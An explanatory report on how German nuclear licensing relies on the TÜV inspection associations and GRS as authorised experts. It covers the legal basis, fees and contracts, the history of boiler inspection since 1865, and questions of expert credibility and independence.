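# GRS and the TÜV organisations as expert bodies in German nuclear licensing

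## Who decides and who advises in German nuclear licensing

In Germany, the ministries of the federal states (Länder) license and supervise nuclear installations. They leave most of the technical checking to outside specialists, most of whom work for the technical inspection associations (Technische Überwachungsvereine, TÜVs). The federal government, which oversees the states, gets its technical advice mainly from the Gesellschaft für Anlagen- und Reaktorsicherheit (GRS), a non-profit company headquartered in Cologne. A person or organisation that a nuclear authority consults under section 20 of the Atomic Energy Act is called an authorised expert (Sachverständiger), and the expert's written assessment is called an expert opinion (Gutachten).

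The authority commissions and pays the expert, then recovers the fee from the operator, the company that holds the licence or has applied for one. The inspected company therefore bears the cost, which raises the question of whether the expert can be trusted. That depends largely on the expert's powers, which are more limited in Germany than outsiders tend to assume, because a TÜV only advises the ministry that makes the decision.

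### The federation and the states

Under the Basic Law, the German constitution, the federation makes nuclear law and the states carry it out on the federation's behalf. The fullest current account of this arrangement is the *Report by the Government of the Federal Republic of Germany* (2025), which the federal environment ministry (BMUKN) prepared for the other parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Because the government is describing its own system, the report is a better guide to the rules than to how well they work.

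Each state government names the ministry that acts as its nuclear authority. This ministry examines applications, grants or refuses licences, sends inspectors into the plants and can order an operator to stop. In Bavaria and Lower Saxony the environment ministry does all of this alone, while in Baden-Württemberg the environment ministry needs the interior ministry's agreement to grant a licence. The federal ministry drafts the laws and technical rules and checks that the states apply them lawfully and sensibly.

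If the federal ministry and a state authority disagree about a case, the ministry first tries to settle the matter by consultation, which according to BMUKN usually succeeds. If consultation fails, the ministry can issue a federal instruction (Weisung), a binding order on how the state authority is to decide. The federation then determines the substance of the decision, but only the state deals with the operator and can take legally binding action towards it. A state ministry may therefore have to issue a decision that its minister opposes.

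Routine matters cause less conflict. Since 1958 federal and Land officials have met in the Länder Committee for Nuclear Energy, which the federal ministry chairs and which usually decides by mutual consent. The two levels have also written a joint supervision manual that sets out who does what in each process.

None of these authorities is large. The directorate for nuclear safety in the federal ministry has around 40 staff, about 25 of them with a scientific or technical background. BMUKN says licensing and supervising a single plant requires 30 to 40 people a year, counting state officials and authorised experts together. It does not give separate figures for officials and experts, which would show how far a state authority can check its experts' work.

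### The advisers

State authorities usually turn to one of three TÜV groups, TÜV SÜD, TÜV Nord or TÜV Rheinland, as the general expert for a plant. Long-term framework agreements oblige the TÜV to keep qualified people available. The same organisation tests components, attends inspections and reviews modifications year after year, so its engineers come to know the whole plant. While the reactors were running, officials from the state authority visited each one about once a week on average, and more often during refuelling and after reportable events. The authorised experts were on site more often than the officials and had a legal right to enter at any time and to demand information.

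For a safety assessment, the experts do their own calculations, preferably with methods and computer codes other than the operator's, because rerunning the operator's program could repeat the operator's mistakes. The TÜV cannot give the operator orders, but if its staff find something that calls for official action, their contract requires them to tell the authority immediately.

Long familiarity with a plant also has drawbacks. A TÜV that has assessed one for twenty years is often judging the consequences of its own earlier opinions, and a ministry that wanted to replace it would have to find another organisation with the same knowledge of the plant.

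GRS is the main expert organisation advising the federal ministry and takes commissions from state authorities only to a very limited extent, according to the page *Authorised experts* on the federal and state governments' joint information portal. Its income comes mainly from publicly funded research and fees for expert opinions. It regularly studies incidents in German and foreign plants and warns other operators where the same thing could happen to them. In recent years, workers dismantling German plants began sawing into a pipe that nobody had cleared for removal and cut another that was still in operation, partly because markings were unclear or missing. GRS sent out an information notice in 2023 and reported the events to the incident system of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

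According to GRS's *Company* page, the federation holds 46 per cent of the company's shares, the TÜVs together hold another 46 per cent, and North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria hold 4 per cent each. When the federal ministry asks GRS about a plant on which a TÜV has advised the state, it is therefore consulting a company that the TÜVs nearly half own. The shareholdings alone are not evidence that the TÜVs interfere in GRS's technical work, but they are relevant to whether a TÜV opinion and a GRS opinion should be counted as independent.

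The Reactor Safety Commission (RSK) advises the federal ministry on questions of principle and on individual cases. It dates from 1958 and, according to the portal's page *Advisory committees*, has two younger sister bodies for radiological protection and nuclear waste. Its members serve on an honorary basis and come mainly from universities, research institutes, expert organisations and industry. They take no instructions, but the ministry appoints them and, according to BMUKN, the commission publishes its results after the ministry has approved them. State authorities decide for themselves whether a recommendation applies to their plants.

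A few smaller firms take on special questions. Physikerbüro Bremen and the Öko-Institut, a research institute that grew out of the anti-nuclear movement, work for both the federal ministry and the states. BMUKN lists Brenk Systemplanung among the federal advisers and ESN Sicherheit und Zertifizierung among the firms that state authorities commission.

### From application to licence

An operator who wants a licence applies in writing to the authority of the state where the installation is located. The central document is the safety analysis report, which describes the plant's design and possible effects. According to the European Nuclear Society's *licensing procedure* entry, third parties must be able to judge from the report whether the plant might affect their rights. The operator also submits plans, drawings, an account of the expected waste and evidence of the responsible staff's qualifications.

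The state authority then commissions its authorised experts, who state in writing whether the project meets the requirements for nuclear safety and radiation protection. Other public bodies comment on matters within their responsibilities. If the state authority considers the case significant, it also informs the federal ministry, which can comment on the draft decision, often with help from its commissions and GRS.

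Citizens take part through a separate process, which the law required for construction licences and still requires for the first licence to decommission a plant. The authority makes the documents available for inspection near the site for two months, collects objections, and holds a hearing where objectors, the applicant and officials debate them. It must then weigh the objections and give reasons for its decision. For decommissioning, the whole procedure takes four to six years on average.

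The state ministry signs the decision and is not bound by the expert opinion. BMUKN describes the officials' task as reaching their own judgement. They have to verify that the experts have covered every relevant area and then decide, sometimes based on several differing statements. Some state authorities employ technical coordinators who specialise in one field for this purpose. BMUKN gives no figures on how often a ministry overrules its general expert.

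A favourable expert opinion may not settle the case, because the authority may still have discretion to refuse a licence. Whether section 7(2) of the Atomic Energy Act allows this, and how far, is a legal question. The environment ministry (formerly BMU) has a legal opinion on this question on its website, written for the fuel plant at Lingen in Lower Saxony. Anyone who disagrees with the outcome can take the state authority to an administrative court.

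### What is left to license

No nuclear power plant in Germany produces electricity any more. A 2002 amendment made an orderly phase-out one of the purposes of the Atomic Energy Act. In 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, parliament ended the authorisation of the Krümmel plant and the seven oldest reactors to generate power, and set final dates for the remaining nine, the last of them 31 December 2022. Because of Russia's war against Ukraine and the energy crisis that followed, three plants, Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim II, were allowed to keep running past that date on the fuel they already had. They stopped on 15 April 2023.

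Section 7(1) of the Act rules out licences for new commercial power reactors. In 2024, the research service of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, pointed out that the ban does not cover major modifications of existing plants. However, BMUKN reports no modification licences for power operation between 2022 and 2024.

A reversal of the nuclear exit looks unlikely for now. In March 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Aussprache zum Kernenergiegipfel in Paris* (2026), only the far-right AfD called for a return to nuclear power, and a speaker for the governing Christian Democrats said it was too late to restart the closed plants. Chancellor Friedrich Merz personally thinks leaving nuclear power was a strategic mistake, but Deutschlandfunk's *Mini-AKW, große Hoffnungen* reports that he also calls the exit irreversible. Some politicians want Germany to consider small modular reactors, but AFP's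 *Fachleute im Bundesumweltministerium* (2026) reports that the country has no concrete plans for them and that specialists in the environment ministry consider them uneconomic.

The authorities and their experts still have plenty of work. State authorities have granted decommissioning licences for all the closed power plants, and dismantling will need supervision for many years. On 12 November the Bundestag (2026) asked the government to push ahead with dismantling together with the states, and to revise the rules on measuring buildings before they are released for demolition. Six research reactors were in operation in May 2025, with thermal outputs ranging from 0.1 watts to 20 megawatts. The uranium enrichment plant at Gronau and the fuel plant at Lingen are also still operating.

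For spent fuel, the Federal Office for the Safety of Nuclear Waste Management (BASE), which the federation has built up since 2016, issues the storage licences rather than a state ministry. These licences generally run for 40 years. BMUKN concedes that Germany will miss its target of choosing a site for a final repository by 2031, so the storage facilities will have to hold the fuel for longer than planners once hoped.

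The federal and state governments can still disagree over such installations. In October 2026 the press release *Dreist* (2026) described a dispute over a planned project with the Russian state company Rosatom in the Emsland, the district around Lingen. Lower Saxony's environment minister objected to the federal government's reply to his letter about the project. The federal government had no safety concerns, and approval was expected soon, according to the release.

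### Credible to whom

People who ask whether the German experts were credible often have different audiences in mind. An expert may fully satisfy a ministry but convince nobody at a public hearing, or the reverse.

For a state authority, an expert is credible if an official can base a decision on their opinion. The expert must be competent, address every relevant question and report bad news early enough. The official must also be sure whom the expert is working for. Officials are better placed than anyone else to judge credibility, because they deal with the same experts for years and see how earlier assessments turned out.

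Courts review the expert's work only indirectly, because neighbours challenging a licence and operators challenging a refusal both sue the state authority. The judges cannot redo technical calculations, such as those for a pipe break, but they can examine whether the authority investigated everything it had to and had good reason to rely on the expert's findings. A technically sound opinion may still be no help in court if the authority asked the expert the wrong question.

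The operator has the most direct stake in licensing but gets the least attention in this discussion. It pays for the examination, knows its plant better than anyone and can recognise sloppy work. It has reason to value an examiner who applies the same rules from year to year and whose approval will hold up in court, because a licence that is overturned after years of construction is worth very little. No doubt some operators have wanted a lenient examiner, as one would expect. Operators also find it convenient to deal with an examiner they know, but that familiarity makes other people suspicious.

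Residents near a plant can read the safety analysis report, but few can check its analysis. They have to judge the expert by who chose and paid them, whether they have ever given a negative assessment, and what happened afterwards. Visible ties to the government make an expert more credible only while residents trust the government. In a state whose ministers were campaigning for the plant, being chosen by the ministry could make the expert less credible.

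Critics of nuclear power with scientific training want to see the assumptions behind an expert's calculation, such as which accidents it includes, what failure rates it uses, and which studies it leaves out. An expert's independence from the operator does not satisfy them if the expert shares the operator's belief that the technology is acceptable. From the 1970s, they responded with counter-expertise, technical assessments by people critical of a project, which they set against the official expert opinion. The Öko-Institut began on the critics' side, and the federal ministry (BMUKN) now names it among the expert organisations it draws on. Its opinion may still reassure a critic who is not reassured by a TÜV opinion, even where the two organisations have found the same thing.

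## Steam boilers and the first private inspectors

The TÜVs began as associations of factory owners who wanted someone to check their steam boilers, almost a century before Germany had nuclear plants for them to assess. Several features of the nuclear system, including the fee that the inspected company pays, date from that time.

### A brewery in Mannheim

On 28 January 1865 a steam boiler exploded in a brewery in central Mannheim, the largest industrial town in the Grand Duchy of Baden, killing the boiler attendant and seriously injuring four other men. According to Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a local history page, the boiler had a crack in its shell, lost water, and burst as the pressure rose. An inspector could have found the crack in time, but Baden had no boiler inspections. Prussia, which was less liberal in such matters, had required approval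 for boilers since 1831 and regular inspection by officials since 1856.

Baden's government and the boiler owners both wanted an inspection association of the kind Britain already had. On 6 January 1866, 22 businessmen (some accounts say twenty) founded the Gesellschaft zur Überwachung und Versicherung von Dampfkesseln, a society for the supervision and insurance of steam boilers. It was the first inspection society on the European mainland. Few other owners joined until 1868, when Baden's trade ministry called on all boiler owners to become members.

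The society could now afford an engineer, and in October 1868 it hired the 29-year-old Carl Isambert. He toured the grand duchy to examine members' boilers and found bad designs and defective fittings, including wedged safety valves. Many owners and their staff did not know how to run a boiler safely or economically, so he taught them. Members now got regular visits from a specialist whom few could have employed alone.

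Isambert had far fewer complaints on his second tour. A year later he told the general meeting that none of the boilers he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding. He also said that some owners awaited him "like a sick person awaits a doctor". His account calls for caution because he was describing his own success to the people who paid him, but an inspector out to please the owners would have left out a finding as specific and embarrassing as a wedged safety valve.

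Owners elsewhere copied the idea, founding associations in Hamburg in 1869, in Munich in 1870, and in Elberfeld and Barmen, now part of Wuppertal, in 1872. Within ten years of the Mannheim association's founding, there were twenty.

### Who loses money when a boiler bursts

An inspector's incentives depend partly on who pays for a mistake, and this differed between the British and American boiler inspectors of the period and their German counterparts.

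Engineers and mill owners met in Manchester in 1854 and the following year founded an association later known as the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Its founders promised members periodic inspections to protect against explosions, and lower fuel bills, since the inspecting engineer could also show them how to burn coal more efficiently. The fuel savings gave owners a reason to let him in even if they thought their boilers were safe. If a boiler still exploded, its owner and the people nearby bore the loss. Voluntary inspection did not quickly end explosions across the country. Britain recorded nearly 500 in the 1860s, which killed over 700 people.

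The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspection together with insurance. Members of a local engineering club had proposed the combination before the Civil War, when American boilers were exploding about once every four days. An insurer that passes a cracked boiler has to pay if the boiler explodes, so its inspectors have a financial reason to be strict. But the insurer can instead accept a bad boiler and charge a higher premium, and its own loss is capped at the insured amount.

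The Mannheim society's name and first articles also provided for insurance, but inspection became the main work of the German associations. An association that only inspects risks its reputation if a boiler bursts, but the owner bears the loss of the boiler. The members shared an interest in strictness, since every explosion at a member's factory strengthened the case for sending in state officials. A single owner with an old boiler and a tight budget might still want a more lenient inspection. The association could resist him more easily than an engineer he had hired himself could, because the members employed its engineer jointly.

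### From private service to state task

In Prussia the associations developed alongside an existing state inspectorate. Poerschke (1911) recounts in *Die Entwicklung der Gewerbeaufsicht in Deutschland* that the Prussian state first regulated how owners installed and ran their boilers, then found that rules alone did not keep boilers safe in use. A law of May 1856 introduced recurring inspections and assigned them to the royal district building officials. Owners had to admit these officials and pay fees for the inspections.

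The officials inspected boilers only from the outside. They could check that the safety devices worked while the boiler was running, but finding corrosion or cracks on the inside meant shutting it down and climbing in, which the law did not provide for. Poerschke explains the early Prussian associations as an attempt by owners to supply these internal inspections. Private inspection was more thorough than public inspection in this respect.

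From 1871, the state accepted private inspection as a substitute for its own, exempting owners who belonged to an association from inspection by a state inspector. Owners could choose who examined their boilers, but they could no longer go without an examination. Baden, too, had a boiler law by 1874, which obliged owners to admit official experts, provide the labour and equipment they needed, and pay the costs. These experts were at first state employees. A directory of Baden's public offices lists the district mechanical engineers of the state railway under *Dampfkessel-Ueberwachung* (boiler supervision).

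Around 1900 the states went further and began to hand their own inspection duties to the associations, whose engineers then acted on the state's behalf. According to Meile der Innovationen, the states wanted to save money and the companies wanted to keep state officials out of their factories. Neither motive has much to do with the quality of the inspections, although the states would hardly have delegated them to incompetent engineers.

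The change was gradual. Oldenburg's boiler rules still contained a section on inspection by state officials in 1902 or later. In Baden, the statistics in *Die Dampfkesselüberwachung in Baden im Jahrzehnt 1900/1909* draw on the registers of both authorities and inspection societies. They show 2,350 boiler owners in 1900 and 2,573 in 1909.

The associations also acquired common technical standards. Until 1881 each engineer largely decided for himself what made a boiler sound. That year the field gained binding principles for testing materials, and in 1884 it gained guidelines for calculating the strength of boiler shells. An outsider can more easily check an inspection based on a written standard than one based on an expert's personal judgement.

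As new machines came into use, the authorities turned to the same engineers to inspect lifts, electrical installations and mountain railways. When Baden required an expert's report for every new motor vehicle in 1906, it gave the work to the Mannheim society, which sent twelve boiler engineers to the car maker Benz for training. Nobody else had inspectors ready, and the states were later in much the same position with nuclear reactors.

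### Did the inspections work?

The TÜVs present this history as a success story and have figures to support it. TÜV Rheinland reports 18 explosions among 60,000 German boilers in 1879 and 14 among 140,000 twenty years later, a fall from three explosions per 10,000 boilers to one. TÜV NORD's *From DÜV to TÜV* (2016) counts more than 200 explosions between 1877 and 1890, which killed nearly 200 people.

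These are company histories, and their figures begin about a decade after Isambert's first tour, so they cannot show how common explosions were before the associations existed. The claim that accidents fell quickly in the first years therefore rests mainly on the associations' own accounts.

Several other things could explain the later fall. Manufacturers were using better materials and designs, and owners were replacing old boilers. Stokers received more training, some of it in schools that the associations ran. Careful owners may also have been the first to join, in which case members would have had fewer accidents even without inspections.

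State inspection also continued. By 1900, according to TÜV NORD, 28 associations with 273 engineers were monitoring 89,000 boilers, more than 300 for each engineer. If TÜV Rheinland's total of 140,000 counts the same kinds of boiler, the associations did not monitor over a third of them. Comparing members' and non-members' boilers in the same years would give much better evidence of the associations' effect, but neither company offers such a comparison. The associations probably prevented explosions, since their engineers found and corrected dangerous defects, but how much of the fall in explosions was due to them is unknown.

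### Fourteen districts

The associations lost part of their independence under the Nazis. The most detailed account is *Kraftfahrsachverständige und Fahrlehrer*, a scholarly chapter on vehicle inspectors and driving instructors in the Nazi period. In 1936 the transport minister ordered the associations to join a single national federation. On 19 March 1938 the economics minister divided the country into 14 inspection districts by ordinance, and the 37 existing associations had to merge into 14, against the federation's will. The associations also took the name Technischer Überwachungsverein in this period.

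The ministry made membership compulsory for companies whose installations needed inspection. It also introduced the leader principle, under which an advisory board and the ministry appointed each association's chairman. Owners had previously joined voluntarily and chosen the leaders themselves. The associations now became regional monopolies under ministerial control, although they remained private associations in law. In September 1938 the federation's chairman openly complained of a spirit of "police tutelage".

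Adolf Hühnlein, who led the Nazi Party's motor corps, the NSKK, tried to take the vehicle inspectors out of the associations and put them under his own command. He accused the associations of charging too much and of being tied to industry. The transport ministry answered that the inspectors would be less impartial in the corps, which had industrialists and garage owners among its members. It also feared that inspections would get worse, and it did not want to give orders to people who answered to the party. Other ministries agreed, and Hühnlein withdrew his request in February 1939.

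He still won a say over who could become a vehicle inspector. The associations kept control of the technical work, but new candidates needed the corps's approval and had to prove "Aryan" descent.

### What survived after 1945

According to TÜV Rheinland's history, the TÜVs resumed their tradition of autonomy after the war, but the legal change took longer. In Bavaria, the rules of 1938 to 1940 formally lapsed only in May 1959, when a new state ordinance replaced them. The ordinance, published in the state's official gazette, the Bayerisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt (1959), shows in detail how a German state tried to make private inspectors trustworthy.

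An inspection organisation still had to consist mostly of members who operated the kinds of installation it inspected. The ordinance therefore did not try to separate the inspectors from industry. It tried to remove the reasons why an inspector might favour a member:

- The organisation could not run a business for profit, and it needed the labour ministry's consent to spend any surplus from inspection fees on something else.
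- Inspectors received salaries in line with those of comparable public employees, as well as a pension.
- An inspector had to refuse a job if he had a financial or personal interest in the installation, its owner or its operator.
- The ministry had to approve the appointment and dismissal of the managing director, and could send representatives to board and members' meetings.

Federal regulations set the fees, which the owner paid to the responsible inspection organisation. The ministry could recognise only as many organisations as proper inspection throughout Bavaria required, and only if their number did not endanger the inspectors' independence. The government saw competition between inspectors as a danger to impartiality. Under these limits, an owner who disliked a strict inspector could not easily switch to another. This protection lasted until the regional monopolies ended decades later.

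The ministry could also withdraw recognition from an organisation, and had to withdraw it from an individual inspector whose conscientious and impartial work was no longer assured. These rules gave officials good reason for confidence but gave the public much less, because inspectors had to keep what they learned at work confidential and the ordinance did not require anyone to publish inspection results.

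### From boilers to reactors

The Atomic Energy Act followed in December 1959 and came into force at the start of 1960. Germany's first nuclear power station, at Kahl in Bavaria, began supplying electricity in 1961. Much of a nuclear plant was familiar to a boiler inspector. At Kahl, water boiled in a steel pressure vessel and the steam drove a turbine, so cracks, welds and safety valves still mattered.

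The state ministries now had to license reactors and probably had few specialists of their own. But they had supervised the TÜVs' engineers for years, and owners were used to paying the TÜVs' fees. In the 1960s the ministries came to use the TÜVs as their usual authorised experts.

Reactor work differed from boiler inspection in ways that affected how far people could trust it. A boiler inspector certified his test result with his organisation's seal and stamp, but on a reactor his organisation only advised. The electricity companies also ran large conventional boilers, which made them natural members of the associations that now advised the state on their reactors.

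Boiler inspectors had tens of thousands of boilers to learn from, and their mistakes sometimes came to light when a boiler exploded. There were only a handful of reactors and very few accidents, so a TÜV could be wrong about an emergency cooling system for years without anyone noticing. Its record with boilers was good evidence that it could judge a pressure vessel, but weaker evidence that it could judge how a whole reactor would behave in an accident that had never happened. In 1965 the TÜVs set up a joint institute for reactor safety, which later became part of GRS.

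## The authority appoints the expert and the operator pays

When the state ministries began to send TÜV engineers into nuclear plants, they needed a legal basis for giving a private organisation access and for billing the operator. The Atomic Energy Act provides both in three consecutive sections, headed "Government supervision", "Authorised experts" and "Costs" in the bilingual *Atomic Energy Act* (2016).

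### Sections 19, 20 and 21

Under section 19, the state authority supervises a plant from the start of construction to the end of decommissioning. If the operator breaks the law or the terms of its licence, or if radiation could endanger people or property, the authority can order protective measures, decide where radioactive material must be kept, or stop the plant.

Section 20 allows the authority to consult authorised experts when it licenses or supervises a plant, and is the basis for the experts' right to enter the plant and demand information. The authority does not have to use experts, but according to BMUKN the states do so "regularly and extensively" because the inspections are large and require many scientific disciplines and special equipment.

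The ministry pays the expert from a budget that the state parliament approves. Under Section 21, it can then charge the amount to the operator, who pays the state treasury. Section 21(2) limits this charge to what is reasonable, given the specialist knowledge the work requires and how difficult it is.

BMUKN concludes that this prevents the operator from influencing the assessment, which is a slight overstatement. The operator cannot choose the more lenient of two experts or withhold payment until it sees a favourable result. A manufacturer can do both under client-paid certification, which is how the TÜVs earn money in some of their other markets. But a nuclear operator could still influence the assessment in ways the payment rules don't address, because it writes most of the documents the expert reads and its engineers may have dealt with the same TÜV engineers for twenty years.

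Under this arrangement, money might lead the expert to do too much work rather than too little. An expert who charges by the hour earns more by examining a question for longer, and a ministry that can pass on the bill has little financial reason to stop this. The operator loses if the expert does too much, and the limit in section 21(2) is there to protect it. For safety, an incentive to check too much is better than an incentive to check too little.

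The law does not allow the federal ministry (BMUKN) to charge operators for federal oversight, so taxpayers pay for the advice that GRS gives the ministry. BMUKN receives about 65 million euros a year for safety research, special studies, its advisory commissions and similar work. In this role GRS does not depend on the operators' money, even indirectly, but it depends heavily on the federal government.

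### A contract for Philippsburg and Neckarwestheim

A state ministry may have to put expert work out to tender, and the notices show what it expects from an expert. On 31 March 2023, two weeks before the Neckarwestheim II reactor shut down permanently, the Baden-Württemberg Environment Ministry in Stuttgart issued a call for bids, *Vergabe von Sachverständigenleistungen nach § 20 AtG* (2023). It covered expert services for the state's nuclear power plants at Philippsburg and Neckarwestheim, in two lots.

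The first lot mainly covered events that operators must report to the authority. For each event, the expert would assess how serious it was, analyse the cause, propose remedies and consider whether the same thing could happen elsewhere in the plant or in other plants. The expert would also regularly walk through the areas that matter most for safety, check that the systems there were in working order, and look at samples of the operating records.

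The second lot covered the spent fuel stores at the two sites, including reportable events and minor modifications. Spent fuel stays dangerous long after a reactor closes, so this work will continue for many years.

Any company could bid, but the ministry set conditions that few could meet:

- A bidder had to show at least one comparable assignment that was still running or dated from the previous two years.
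- It had to name the people responsible for the work, and offer at least two experts in each field. The first lot had eight fields, from materials science to reactor physics.
- Each person needed clearance under the Act's reliability check.
- The ministry and the operators had to be able to reach the expert around the clock. For the first lot, the right specialists had to be available remotely within two hours and on site within eight.
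- Bidders had to disclose their corporate ties and shareholdings, with percentages.

Only bidders for the first lot had to declare that they were not the general expert for Baden-Württemberg's nuclear power plants. The ministry did not explain this condition in the notice, but it probably wanted to prevent the general expert from investigating its own work. When a component fails, the general expert may have inspected or approved it earlier and missed something. The condition allowed the ministry to keep an adviser who had long known the plants and have someone else look at the cases where that adviser might have been wrong.

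The ministry gave cost 200 points and quality 100. Cost included the amount of expert time as well as hourly rates and travel, so a bidder who planned to spend less time on the work may have scored better. This is an odd thing to reward in a safety inspector, particularly when the operator ultimately pays. But the ministry can recover only reasonable fees, and a low price is easier to defend if the operator objects. It also checked every bidder's qualifications separately, so price mattered only among companies that had already shown they were competent.

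Bidding closed on 3 May, and the Baden-Württemberg Environment Ministry concluded both contracts on 15 June, according to its award notice under the same title. It received two bids for the first lot and chose TÜV NORD EnSys, based in Hamburg. ESN Sicherheit und Zertifizierung won the second lot against two competitors. No bids came from abroad. The ministry entered the value of each contract as one euro, evidently a placeholder, so the public cannot see what the operators will have to reimburse.

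The contracts run from October 2023 to September 2027, and the ministry can extend them by up to two years. Under the first contract, TÜV NORD EnSys assesses an event and may propose a remedy. The ministry then decides whether to accept the proposal and, if necessary, uses section 19 to order the operator to act.

The Schleswig-Holstein Environment Ministry did publish the value of a smaller contract, concerning a store for low- and intermediate-level waste at Brunsbüttel. *Sachverständigentätigkeiten für Prüftätigkeiten im Rahmen der atom- und strahlenschutzrechtlichen Aufsicht* (2020) gives it as 214,000 euros before tax. Price counted for only 30 per cent of the score, the bidder's concept for 50 and its staff for 20, almost the reverse of Baden-Württemberg's priorities.

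But these weightings made no difference, because there was only one bid. TÜV NORD EnSys and ESN submitted it together, though they won separate lots in Baden-Württemberg three years later. Joint bids are legal and may make sense when each company has specialists that the other lacks, but they also show how small the market is. A ministry can choose its expert freely under the Act, but it may receive only one offer.

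### Rules for the expert's work

Several safeguards govern how an expert works after winning a contract. Most are terms of the contract rather than provisions of the Act, so enforcing them is mainly up to the ministry.

The first requirement is impartiality. BMUKN says the contracts oblige experts to be independent of the economic interests of the operators they assess. The broader clause used in Schleswig-Holstein required the expert to work without prejudice, without regard to the parties or persons involved, and free from instructions about the result. Under that wording, the expert must also be impartial towards the ministry, which matters when a state government wants a particular outcome.

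The engineers who write the opinions do not have to follow technical instructions from anyone. Taken literally, this protects them from their own managers as well as from officials. The ministry knows their names, so it can ask whether the person who assessed a pressure vessel was qualified and put further questions to that person directly. An anonymous opinion from a large organisation would be harder to challenge.

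The ministry always decides the scope of the work, which gives it considerable influence over what an opinion contains. If it asks only whether a new pump meets the standard, it may not learn that the pipe next to the pump is corroded. This risk is smaller because experts must immediately tell the authority about anything they find that calls for official action, even if it is outside the scope. The duty also prevents delay, since the experts at Brunsbüttel had to report to the ministry only every six months and could otherwise have held bad news until the next report.

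The experts' own calculations are a limited safeguard. According to BMUKN, experts "preferably" use different methods and computer codes from the applicant's, so they do not have to. Even a different code is little help if both calculations start from the same experimental data or leave out the same kind of accident, because both can then produce nearly the same wrong answer.

The expert's opinion does not bind the authority. This keeps responsibility with officials who answer to an elected minister, but it also lets a ministry ignore a warning, and the public may have difficulty finding out. Under the Schleswig-Holstein contract, the expert could show its opinions to others only with the ministry's consent, and the ministry held all rights to them. Confidentiality is understandable where an opinion contains security details or trade secrets. But although the contract protects the expert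 well against the operator, a TÜV that thinks the ministry has misused its opinion cannot simply publish the text.

### What the expert checks against

An expert's opinion is easier to judge if it compares the plant with a written standard, but the most important standard in nuclear licensing is rather general. The Act requires the precautions against damage that are necessary according to the state of the art in science and technology. This test is demanding because it changes as knowledge improves, so a design that satisfied the experts when the plant was built may no longer do so if research reveals a new way for it to fail.

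More detailed rules define what the test requires in practice. They include the ordinances under the Act, the guidelines that the federal ministry publishes in the Federal Gazette, and the standards of the Nuclear Safety Standards Committee (KTA), which cover particular components and systems. The federal and state authorities develop many of the rules together, so that a TÜV in Bavaria and a TÜV in Lower Saxony apply the same ones. Before the federal ministry updates an ordinance or guideline, it compares the German text with the current safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

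The experts also check the operator's conduct against the conditions in its licence, its operating procedures and the limits on radioactive releases, which are specific to each plant. The rules for power plants apply to research reactors in a graded form, according to how dangerous the reactors are. The authorities have had a guideline on this since October 2023.

An expert's judgement matters more under some of these rules than others. A laboratory can measure whether a release exceeded its limit, and another laboratory with a sample can repeat the measurement. But competent people may disagree about whether a twenty-year-old analysis still reflects the state of the art. At Brunsbüttel, the project leader's tasks included following developments in science and technology. The ministry was therefore paying the expert partly to tell it when the standard had changed, which is the point officials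 are least able to check by looking up the answer.

An operator needs a licence only for an essential modification, one that could have more than an obviously insignificant effect on safety, even if the effect is an improvement. BMUKN gives an increase in a reactor's thermal output as an example and says that a plant undergoes very few such changes in its lifetime. Operators only have to report lesser modifications to the supervisory authority. Most expert opinions on a plant therefore never lead to a new licence. They concern repairs, tests, incidents and small changes, which make up the bulk of supervision and attract little public attention.

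### Fees and staff

The operator pays the authority's fees and, as an additional expense, the expert's remuneration. According to BMUKN, a licence for a modification costs between 500 euros and one million euros. For supervision, the authority charges either for each activity or an annual lump sum, between 25 and 500,000 euros. The ranges are wide because the same rules cover trivial approvals and very large projects.

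If the ratio of 30 to 40 officials and experts per plant also applied at the beginning of 2011, the 17 power reactors then authorised to operate required 510 to 680 people. The federal ministry's directorate for nuclear safety is much smaller, although it does not inspect plants itself.

In the state ministries, the same officials may choose the experts, manage their contracts and evaluate their statements. They do not specialise strictly in licensing, inspection or review, and BMUKN says that their work requires broad, general knowledge above all. They can notice when an opinion leaves out a system, contradicts an earlier one or rests on an outdated document. They can also ask the expert to explain a result, and commission someone else if they are not satisfied. But they usually cannot repeat a calculation of how a fuel rod behaves when cooling fails.

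The Act leaves the authority free to reject a TÜV's opinion, but an official needs a reason to do so, and without specialist colleagues he may be unable to find one. If he then accepts the opinion, people outside the ministry cannot tell whether he was convinced or lacked the expertise to disagree.

The problem may be getting worse. BMUKN reports that many experienced officials have retired in recent years or will do so soon, and that ministries often have to fill their posts with people who have no nuclear knowledge. It assumes that a new official takes three years to train fully. The ministries try to prevent the loss of knowledge through interviews, handovers and a web portal, shared with the expert organisations, that holds more than 130,000 documents. The portal probably preserves what an experienced inspector wrote down better than his sense of when an operator's explanation sounds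 wrong.

### The price of a long partnership

Framework agreements with the TÜVs partly make up for the ministries' lack of specialists, because they give the TÜVs a reason to keep staff they might otherwise be unable to afford. According to BMUKN, the agreements also keep the general expert in the plant almost permanently.

The disadvantages are harder to observe. A ministry that publicly rejects its general expert's opinion invites questions about all the decisions it has based on that expert's earlier work. The TÜV could lose a contract that supports a whole department, so it may hesitate to criticise the ministry's handling of a case. Neither has much to gain from reopening an assessment that both have relied on for years. Even honest people tend to look less closely at conclusions they have already endorsed.

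Regularly replacing the general expert would reduce the problem, but knowledge of the plant would be lost. Counter-expertise from nuclear critics is another remedy. Baden-Württemberg chose a more modest solution in 2023, keeping the general expert and giving only certain tasks to an outsider for a limited term. This seems a sensible compromise, but the outsider was another TÜV, whose engineers have much the same training and professional background as the general expert's.

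### What foreign regulators found

Under European law, Germany must examine its own nuclear authorities every ten years and then invite foreign regulators to review them. The IAEA organises these reviews. In April 2019, 17 senior regulators from 16 countries spent almost two weeks comparing the German authorities with the IAEA's standards. They studied documents, interviewed officials and observed inspections at Neckarwestheim. These methods can show whether an authority has suitable rules and staff, but not whether a particular TÜV opinion was correct.

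The standards allow a regulator to use outside advice, but the regulator remains responsible and must be competent enough to assess that advice. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Germany* (2019) found that the federal and state authorities generally had enough qualified staff. The reviewers were less satisfied with the mix of skills at federal level, because the environment ministry and the federal office for nuclear waste employed few engineers and most of their staff had studied law or natural sciences.

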